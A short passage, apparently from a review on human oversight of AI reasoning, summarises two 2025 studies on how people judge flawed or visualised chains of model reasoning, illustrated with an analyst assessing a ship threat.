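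*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who noticed an error reported much less trust, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. People had trouble noticing missing steps, possibly because they filled the gaps themselves. An experienced analyst may be especially good at filling such gaps. If the assistant goes straight from "the transponder is silent" to "the ship is a threat", she can supply the missing argument without realising that the assistant never made it.

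A better layout might make long reasoning easier to inspect. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a model's raw reasoning with two visual versions that showed its structure. People judged the answers correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the visual versions. The questions were easy to verify, so there was little room for improvement. One participant noticed only in a visual version that part of the reasoning was checking the answer. A visual layout would help the analyst find such a check in a long assessment, but someone would still have to change the check's result and rerun the assistant to learn whether the check had affected the recommendation.
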